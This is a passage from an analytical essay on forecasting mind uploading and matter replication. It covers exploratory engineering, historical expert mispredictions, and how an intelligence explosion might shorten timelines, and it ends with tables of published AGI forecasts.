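Drexler's work shows how someone can know a good deal about a future machine without predicting any scientific discovery. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he named his approach "exploratory engineering". An engineer designs a device that nobody can build yet and uses established physics to calculate whether it would work. One workable design is enough to show that such a device is possible, so the engineer can choose simple parts and leave wide margins for error.

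Drexler used proteins, which are chains that fold into complicated shapes, to explain the difference between science and engineering. When he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, biochemists couldn't predict how a long natural protein would fold, and some had given up hope of designing new ones soon. Drexler thought they were confusing prediction with design. Natural proteins did not evolve to fold predictably, but an engineer can choose to make only proteins that do. Later work supported him. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory reported a designed protein with a fold unknown in nature, about 17 years before AI programs could reliably predict most natural folds. Drexler's reasoning was sound, but it could not be used to predict when someone would succeed.

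It is also easier to show from known physics that a device is possible than that it is impossible. To prove a device impossible, a sceptic has to rule out every design, including those that nobody has thought of. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reprints an example from Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape from the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting at the Moon was basically impossible, but a Soviet probe hit it 33 years later. Bickerton had assumed that the fuel must escape too, when in fact a rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth.

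If Drexler's calculations are right, they show that some kind of nanofactory can exist, but not how to make the first one, what it would cost or whether anyone would pay for it. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a 1991 book, claims that people could have analysed molecular nanotechnology, though not built it, using the science of forty years earlier. If so, someone could have shown in about 1951 that it was possible. Nobody has built a nanofactory in the seventy-five years since, even though that proof would have been correct the whole time.

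Computers took even longer to follow their first design. Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards, in 1834. Konrad Zuse finished the first working programmable computer in 1941, 107 years later. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares molecular manufacturing with computing in this period. Engineers knew about electrical relays in the 1820s, and the idea of a stored program followed within a few years, but the article attributes the delay to the lack of a good theory of computation.

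Besides the problems with theory, Babbage ran out of money. In 1842 the British government stopped funding his earlier, simpler calculating machine. The Science Museum in London built one of his calculators in 1991, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, and it worked. But nobody could have predicted from his sound engineering when a government or company would want a computer enough to pay for one.

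In his 1864 memoir, Babbage guessed that half a century might pass before anyone else attempted such a machine. That was a good forecast, since an Irish accountant named Percy Ludgate published a design in 1909. But Ludgate never built his machine either. Zuse used relays instead of Babbage's gears, and nobody has yet built the complete Analytical Engine. We can therefore compare a predicted date for "a programmable computer" with the actual one, but there is still no actual date for the Analytical Engine.

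Exploratory engineering is less useful for uploading. The designer of a nanofactory can choose parts that behave predictably, as Drexler recommended for proteins, but anyone emulating a brain has to copy one that already exists. Engineers can calculate how much computing power a model of every molecule would take, but they can't use known physics to show that anyone will be able to recover the necessary details from a dead brain or find a simpler model that works.

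### How far away flight and atomic energy seemed

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Wilbur admitted this in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes reprints.

Few people in 1901 knew more about the problem of flight than Wilbur Wright. That summer, the Wright brothers' glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures. In the autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that they couldn't rely on those figures. A few months of measurements removed an obstacle that had seemed likely to last for decades.

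Wilbur told his audience in Paris that the mistake had made him give up prediction, but this wasn't quite true. In a letter ten months earlier, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his prediction that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted that his French rivals had expected to surpass the Wrights within three months and still hadn't done so after two years. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Whether this proved Wilbur wrong depends on what counts as solving the problem of flight.

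The physicist Ernest Rutherford, famous for a similar mistake about atomic energy, made a more careful claim than people usually remember. He opened a discussion of atomic transmutation on 11 September 1933, according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). He said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Physicists at the time were firing protons at atomic nuclei, and so few hit their target that the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about that method, and he took the longer-term possibility seriously. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace.

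The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in The Times and thought of another method while walking through London, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013). Nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, but they don't repel neutrons, which have no charge. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the reaction would keep growing. Szilard didn't know of any such element. Physicists didn't discover that neutrons could split uranium until the end of 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942.

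Early in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant a 10% chance, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Less than four years later, he led the team that achieved one. A single success doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate, but it shows how little warning even a leading expert may have.

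The novelist H. G. Wells imagined industrial atomic energy and atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), long before anyone detected a neutron. Szilard recalls in *England 1933* (1967) that he had read the book not long before his own idea and had not suspected that it might come true. Wells foresaw the result without knowing the mechanism, and Popper's argument permits that kind of prediction.

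These stories show that experts can badly misjudge how far off an advance is, and that one discovery can bring it closer within months. They don't show how often this happens, because people repeat the stories in which experts were wrong and rarely quote a scientist who correctly said that something would take a long time. About a third of the long-range forecasts that Mullins scored were successful, so a contributor to Edge's *Predicting the Future* goes too far when he cites Rutherford among his reasons for questioning "the entire business of making predictions".

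### Is fifty years a real boundary?

Writers who distrust distant forecasts disagree about how far ahead predictions become unreliable. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Minsky cites Clarke and puts the limit for predicting the details of technology at about half a century. The economist David Friedman argues in the online magazine Cato Unbound that a confident prediction a century ahead is worth "very nearly nothing" on any major issue except the orbits of asteroids. In *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) suggests only that people should trust predictions less the further ahead they reach.

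Clarke wasn't consistent about dates. In the introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, he wrote that he was concerned only with "what, not with when", and that it made no difference whether something took ten years or ten thousand. He also wrote that he couldn't imagine any achievable feat that would take people more than a hundred years. On the book's cover, his publisher advertised human immortality, and machines that duplicate everything including themselves, as part of life in 2100. *The Shape of the Future*, a 1963 review in the Harvard Crimson, reported that Clarke foresaw immortality "a mere fifty years ahead", which would have been 2013. In about 1970, Clarke wrote in a Caltech magazine that nobody knew when ultra-intelligent machines would arrive, then added that they probably would by 2001.

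Minsky gives two reasons for the fifty-year limit: people who could see a future technology clearly enough to describe it in detail could probably build it much sooner, and social changes are just as hard to guess. The point about detail is a practical version of Popper's argument, and it has the same gap, because a forecaster can give a date without the details. Neither reason explains why the limit is fifty years rather than thirty or eighty. Minsky also thought that molecular manufacturing would make the limit "almost moot", since the fifty years after its arrival could bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times.

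A better reason for caution about forecasts fifty years out is the lack of a record of how accurate such forecasts have been. That limit will move further out as older forecasts reach their target dates and can be checked.

Forecasters who look fifty years ahead also have little to lose if they are wrong. A forty-year-old would be ninety when her forecast came due, so she may never have to explain a mistake and can't learn from it. This gives her less reason to be careful, but a careful forecaster can still be right. In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet he had seen in 1682 would return around 1758. He died in 1742, and an observer spotted the comet on Christmas Day 1758, 53 years after the prediction.

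Over a longer period, research is also more likely to be changed by a new instrument, new funding or a new way of doing experiments. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a change large enough to break existing trends. The chance of at least one such change is then 18% within ten years and 64% within fifty. This is a strong reason to distrust a trend extended for fifty years, but the risk rises smoothly, from 63% after 49 years to 64% after 51. A break becomes more likely than not after 35 years, though that point would move if the yearly chance were different.

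Fifty years is therefore only a convenient round number. How far ahead someone can predict depends much more on what they are predicting, as Friedman's exception for asteroids suggests. Astronomers can predict orbits for a century because they know the laws involved and few other things interfere. Friedman similarly separates the hardware needed for human-level AI from the program. Writing before recent advances, he expected computers as powerful as a human brain within a few decades if hardware kept improving at the same rate, but thought the program might arrive next week, next century or never. He notes that most experts had thought a program that could beat a human champion at Go was at least five to ten years away, until AlphaGo did it.

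The parts of uploading and matter replication differ in how far ahead they can be predicted. Forecasters may be able to predict several decades ahead what mapping neurons will cost, but they may not be able to predict even ten years ahead when a missing discovery about neurons or chemical reactions will be made.

This objection shows that a fixed limit of fifty years is wrong, but it doesn't make the predicted date of an upload reliable. The first upload requires all the parts, so its date is at least as uncertain as the date of the least predictable part, unless another part is sure to take longer. Forecasters can still rule out very early dates, because even if someone discovered the rule about neurons tomorrow, researchers would need years to scan a human brain and trace its wiring.

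This protection lasts only until mapping a human brain becomes affordable, which could take about ten years or about seventy, depending on which cost projection is right. After that, the wait depends mainly on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict well.

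## How an intelligence explosion would shorten the wait

Most of the dates for mind uploading and matter replication rest on the assumption that people will do the research at about today's pace. In an intelligence explosion, machines would do the research and keep getting better at it. A discovery that would take people a century might then take a few years. The exact time would depend on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for microscopes, animals and factories.

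### From Good to Chalmers

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass anybody at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make". If he was right, people who want to upload their minds only have to build an ultraintelligent machine, which will then work out how to emulate a brain.

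The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this event its popular name, the "singularity", in 1983, and spread it with a 1993 article, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, had already used the word in a similar way, according to a colleague's account from 1958. Vinge's version is often called the "event horizon" view because it implies that nobody can predict what will happen after greater-than-human minds arrive. On that view, an explosion would bring dates forward and make them harder to predict.

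Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

Chalmers was more interested in whether the argument works, and he divides it into three steps. First, people will build AI as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will to continue.

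The last step depends on what he calls a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

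Chalmers doubts that returns diminish so quickly. He points out that Alan Turing wasn't vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer and most people design nothing of importance. This example is suggestive, but it is a single success, and it concerns people designing machines rather than machines designing their successors.

He also warns that an explosion in one ability needn't spread to others. Machines that are good at programming might write programs that are even better at programming but not much better at science. An explosion would therefore bring uploading closer only if the improving machines also became good at neuroscience, or at building other machines that were.

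### The series that adds up to four years

Good's argument includes no figure for how long an explosion would take, but a related argument does. Chalmers traces the related argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky published in 1996.

Suppose that AI systems as capable as human engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AI systems then run on the new computers, so they think twice as fast and finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

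2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and slightly less than four years have passed. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

The series has a finite sum because every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the one before, the total is

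2 / (1 − r/2) years, as long as r is less than 2.

With r = 1.5, the total is eight years instead of four. With r = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so each doubling takes two calendar years and there is no explosion. If r is higher, progress slows down.

The argument also holds only if every part of the work speeds up. Suppose each new generation of chips still spends six months in a factory that runs at the same speed as before. The waits are then 2½ years, 1½ years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, and they never fall below six months. Ten doublings take about nine years rather than four, and the total wait has no limit as the doublings continue. Computers would still improve very fast, but at an ordinary exponential rate. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and stopped endorsing its estimate that the singularity would come no later than 2021.

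### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the most detailed recent argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much faster technology would advance if AI could do the thinking that human researchers now do. Their argument doesn't require infinitely fast progress.

"AI research effort" here means the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Better algorithms and larger training runs make it about ten times cheaper each year to run an AI system of a given ability, and the stock of chips for running them grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable systems each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

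MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because an annual increase of 2,400% is 600 times an increase of 4%. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years, so the ratio between doubling times is smaller, at roughly 80. Even so, once AI did as much research as people, it would soon do nearly all of it.

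They call that point "parity" and consider two scenarios for the ten years after it. In the conservative one, training runs can't get larger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, research effort keeps growing 25-fold every year, or about 100-trillion-fold over the decade.

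More research doesn't bring proportionately more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from economics:

yearly growth of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is set at ¾, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, partly because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, represents ideas getting harder to find. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces only about a fifth as much growth.

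If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, which makes it about 3.5 times as advanced after a century. By "a century in a decade", they mean squeezing that improvement into ten years. Research effort has to jump about 21.5 times at the start, because 21.5 to the power of ¾ is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over the decade, that comes to

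21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times the original effort.

The conservative scenario involves ten million times the effort. According to the equation, that would produce more than three hundred years of progress in ten years.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The equation counts only thinking as an input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version, with 70% of the weight on thinking and 30% on physical labour and equipment. If the number of laboratories didn't grow, a century of progress in a decade would take roughly 7,000 times as much thinking as today, instead of 620 times. They allow for 10,000 times, still far less than the conservative scenario provides, and conclude that such a decade is more likely than not.

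In this version, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote, they try an equation better suited to experiments that must be done one after another. Progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, and ten million times the effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast. That is still more than tenfold, but this equation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that with this included, the case "no longer seems clear".

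Historical data can't show which equation is right. By one estimate they cite, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020. Both equations can fit that increase, but they give very different results for a ten-million-fold increase. How plausible their conclusion is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments on a scale nobody has tried.

They also reply that the slowest fields can't hold back the average, because enough advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could amount to a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That is a good answer for predicting the overall pace of technology, but not for predicting a single invention like uploading, which needs every one of its parts. A hundred years of progress in software wouldn't produce an upload if recording from living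 brains had made only ten years' worth.

On matter replication, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes atomically precise manufacturing as one possible result of the explosion and suggests synthetic biology as one route to it. It states that nanotechnology "will probably come late in the technological explosion", but doesn't explain why. It also cites a 2024 essay by Drexler with a more hopeful-sounding title, *AI Has Unblocked Progress toward Generative Nanotechnologies*.

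Uploading has no such place in the order. The long discussion of digital minds is mainly about AI systems. Its closest reference to uploading is a suggestion that governments consider banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent.

### The part of the wait that doesn't shrink

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter for a single invention. Suppose that it would take T years at today's pace, that a share c of that time goes on work AI can speed up, and that AI makes this work s times faster. If the steps follow one another, the new wait is

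T × [(1 − c) + c/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the table, T is 100 years, about the wait implied by the neuroscientists' median date of 2125.

| Share of the wait that AI can speed up | That work goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 years | 51 years | 50 years |
| 80% | 28 years | 21 years | 20 years |
| 95% | 15 years | 6 years | 5 years |
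| 99% | 11 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Beyond a certain point, the length of the wait depends far more on how much of the work AI can speed up than on how fast AI does it. If AI can speed up 80% of a hundred-year wait, making that part a hundred times faster cuts the wait to about 21 years, and making it a million times faster saves less than one more year. If AI can speed up 95% of the wait, a hundredfold gain cuts it to about six years.

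The share c refers to time, not to labour or money. Automating the proofreading of a human connectome would save an enormous amount of labour but perhaps not much time, because a large enough workforce could finish it in a year. An experiment that takes two people ten years costs far less, yet it could delay everything else.

The slow work might also get faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the obstacle, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most useful ones. AI could also learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations, while investors would have good reason to pay for more laboratories. If the slow 20% of a century's work went four times faster, it would take five years instead of twenty. If the other 80% went a hundred times faster, the whole century's work would take just under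 six years.

They also expect robots to take over physical work eventually. Factories that build robots and more factories might double their output every few years, or even every few months. This growth would start fairly slowly, though, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. If uploading research was already waiting for equipment, the growth could come too late to help much.

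### Thinking and waiting in each technology

Nobody has measured c for uploading or matter replication, but we can go through the steps and ask what would limit progress if thinking took almost no time.

| Step | What AI could do by thinking | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a brain | Design faster microscopes | Building them and imaging the tissue |
| Tracing its neurons | Nearly all of it | Running the software |
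| Working out what neurons do | Look for rules in existing data | Recording more living animals |
| Checking the emulation | Compare it with recordings | Seeing how a real brain learns and changes |
| Finding reactions for a nanofactory | Simulate them and choose the best | Testing them with a microscope |
| Designing the factory | Most of it | Testing the parts |
| Building the first factory | Plan the assembly | Making the parts with ordinary tools |

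Scanning a brain is slow, but using more microscopes would speed it up. The Wellcome Trust estimates that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes five years, or 100 microscope-years. Images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 times as much storage, so at the same speed a human scan would take 200,000 to 280,000 microscope-years. Fifty thousand microscopes could do it in four to six years. AI could shorten this by designing a better microscope, but someone would still have to build thousands of them.

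For uploading, the step whose timing is hardest to predict is working out what a neuron does from its structure. Existing recordings and scans of small animals might already contain enough information to infer the rule linking the two, in which case a sufficiently capable AI could find it in days. But the rule might instead depend on measurements that nobody has made, and then the AI would have to wait for experiments. An animal that takes a month to learn something will still take a month, however fast the computers are. Not knowing which is the case makes it hard to predict both how long uploading would take humans and how much an intelligence explosion would shorten that time.

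Matter replication may depend less on waiting than uploading does. Chemical bonds form in a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the time in an atom-placing experiment is spent preparing surfaces, taking images and deciding what to try next. Machines could take over much of that work and run many microscopes at once. This suggests a higher c than for uploading, and is a reason to question the prediction that nanotechnology will come late. But if Smalley was right that the list of reliable reactions is very short, the necessary reactions may not exist, and AI might only help chemists discover this sooner.

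### What AI has already sped up

The best measured example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape a protein will fold into. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters working at the current rate would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold produced in one year.

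That figure overstates the time saved on any particular goal, because nobody would have spent 300 billion hours finding the shape of every protein. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that AlphaFold mainly gives the final shape. It doesn't fully explain why the protein folds that way or predict all its biological properties, and laboratory methods still reveal details that matter for drugs. But someone who wants to use proteins to build molecular machines can now predict a protein's shape by computer instead of spending months in a laboratory.

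Tracing neurons looks like a similar opportunity, and by coincidence the estimated labour is the same, 300 billion hours for a human brain. For a thousand proofreaders to finish a human brain in five years, software would have to eliminate all but about one in every 30,000 of those hours. That target is demanding, but progress towards it is easy to measure.

AlphaFold is a less encouraging precedent for working out what neurons do. Its developers trained it on a large public archive of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades. The equivalent for the brain would be measurements of both the structure and the activity of a large number of neurons, across many animals and cell types. The zebrafish larva with about 70,000 recorded neurons is a start. Until there is much more data of this kind, a program like AlphaFold would have too little to train on, and collecting the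 data is slow physical work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's effect on its own development is the best place to look for the start of an explosion, because the experiments take place inside computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the available figures in September 2026. Several of them suggest a large effect:

- In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
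- Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times.
- Favaro and Clark (2026) report that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures discoveries. People may misjudge their own productivity, and writing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as much progress. In the companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of the gains is hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

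They then ask whether the gains are large enough to feed on themselves. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI keeps improving faster and faster without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort increases;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
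3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is more than 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionately larger one and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, the effect fades.

They use a value of 1 for the first quantity, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index of AI performance, where doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about four and a half points. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%.

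The product is then about 0.6, which means that doubling efficiency at present raises the productivity of AI research by only about half. It would have to double productivity to keep the acceleration going. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet. The gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule one out in the near future.

Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% comes from AI engineers' reports and shares the weaknesses of those reports. The 15% depends on research effort having tripled each year, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that effort may now be growing faster. If it is, and algorithms aren't improving correspondingly faster, the threshold is higher than 15% and the loop is weaker than it looks.

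Even AI research has bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If better ideas can't replace those experiments, a shortage of chips will limit what even a large number of AI researchers can achieve. A study that tried to measure how far ideas can replace experiments was inconclusive. The same disagreement exists about laboratories, but it should be easier to resolve in AI research.

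Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that kind free, the total cost would only halve. The same arithmetic applies to the wait for an upload, measured in years instead of computing costs.

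Finally, they separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate alone, because software can check immediately whether an algorithm runs faster. Neuroscience and chemistry have few tests that quick. Such an explosion could therefore transform AI companies while brain emulation still lacked the experiments it needs.

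These results are compatible with the century-in-a-decade argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI research would accelerate by itself once AI could do all of it. Their conservative scenario doesn't include this acceleration, but it does require AI to reach parity with human researchers and the supply of chips to keep growing. The September 2026 estimate is evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later.

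### If emulated researchers come first

Brain emulation could also come first and start the intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson explored a world of emulated workers in *The Age of Em* (2016), and Chalmers treats emulation as one possible route to human-level AI.

Chalmers points out that emulation alone wouldn't lead to greater-than-human intelligence. Beyond a certain point, making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Programmers can usually improve a program they wrote or trained, but an emulation might work without anybody understanding it well enough to make it more intelligent. He thinks emulations could still speed up the search for a better way to reach greater-than-human intelligence. They could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, people might learn to modify them, and studying them could teach researchers how thinking works.

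A thousand emulated scientists running at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 years of thinking every year. But the first emulations might be much slower than people. At the speed of the Fudan University simulation, it would take 120 emulations to do one person's work.

How quickly emulations improved would depend on whether neuroscience or computing power was the last obstacle. Suppose a project can afford enough computing power to run one emulation 15 years before neuroscientists learn how to build it. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years, the same budget will by then pay for a thousand emulations. If computing power is the last obstacle instead, the budget will pay for only one at first, and the intelligence explosion would start slowly or not at all.

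Progress so far fits the other order better, since AI systems trained on data already do some AI research, while nobody has yet emulated a worm. The order matters for predicting when the first upload will happen, because an explosion that begins with emulated people can't shorten the wait for the first of them. It could make later uploads cheaper and bring matter replication forward, but the first human emulation would have to come from human research at its ordinary pace.

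## Forecasting with and without an intelligence explosion

Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, which makes it hard to defend either an earliest or a latest date for mind uploading or matter replication. A forecast of "not for fifty years" is safe only if no explosion happens in that time. Even if none ever happens, forecasters still cannot set a latest date, because human research at its ordinary pace need not succeed by any particular time.

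In the Cold Takes essay series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky estimates that AI able to automate scientific research has a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. He also imagines a "conservative" reader who agrees that people will one day be able to settle the galaxy but expects this to take 500 years, or 100,000 if civilisations keep collapsing. Someone could hold the same view about uploading, and no current laboratory result would disprove it.

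### A forecast with two branches

Suppose a forecaster divides the future into two branches. In the early branch, an intelligence explosion leads to a human upload between 2035 and 2060, with every year equally likely. In the late branch, research continues at its ordinary pace, and the chance of an upload rises linearly from zero in 2025 to 10% by 2075, then linearly to 50% by 2125. The dates in the late branch match the medians from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, though some respondents may already have allowed for help from AI.

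If w is the weight on the early branch, the chance of an upload by year t is

P(t) = w × E(t) + (1 − w) × L(t),

where E(t) and L(t) are the chances by that year within the early and late branches. With a weight of 55%, the chance by 2056 is 0.55 × 84% + 0.45 × 6.2%, or about 49%, so the median falls in that year. With a weight of 30%, the whole early branch supplies only 30 of the 50 percentage points needed. The late branch takes until about 2098 to supply the other 20.

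| Weight on early branch | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 | After 2125 or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 58% | 69% | 23% | 2056 |
| 45% | 30% | 49% | 62% | 28% | 2070 |
| 30% | 22% | 35% | 51% | 35% | 2098 |

Cutting the weight from 55% to 30% is a moderate change of opinion that lowers the chance of an upload by 2060 by 23 percentage points, but it makes the median 42 years later. The early branch ends in 2060 and the late branch adds very little probability until 2075, so a moderate cut in the weight can move the median from before 2060 to after 2075.

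With a weight of 45%, the median falls inside that gap, in 2070. The forecaster gives less than a 2% chance of an upload arriving from 2060 to 2075, so a reader who is told "2070" will prepare for years in which the forecaster hardly expects one. News about AI can also move the median by decades, even if nobody has learned anything new about brains. Stating the weight and the chances for several different years avoids both problems.

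Even a small weight on the early branch makes it harder to rule out an upload within the next fifty years. The late branch alone gives about an 11% chance of an upload by 2076. Giving the early branch a 10% weight raises this to about 20%.

The example favors uploading by assuming that every future in the early branch includes an upload. A real explosion might end in disaster, or people might use it for other things. Nobody has surveyed chemists about matter replication as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, so a forecaster would have to guess the late branch for matter replication as well.

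### Current forecasts for advanced AI

The weight combines the chance that an intelligence explosion begins early enough with the chance that an upload then follows by 2060. Published AI forecasts cover only the first chance, and their definitions of advanced AI vary widely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

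If AGI by 2050 led to uploads by 2060 in three-quarters of cases, the early branch would have a weight of 30%. A weight of 55% would require about a 73% chance of AGI by 2050. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since AGI that arrived in 2050 would have just ten years to produce an upload.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, has two questions with definitions that are easier to meet. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass several set tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. For the "first general AI system", the requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions. In July 2026 the forecasters' dates were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

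The wording of a survey question can affect a forecast as much as evidence does. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey covered 1,580 researchers, after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. A forecaster who used the first date would give much more weight to an early intelligence explosion than one who used the second.

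The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has recently changed its forecast dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026 the group was moving its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

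The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

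| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
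| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

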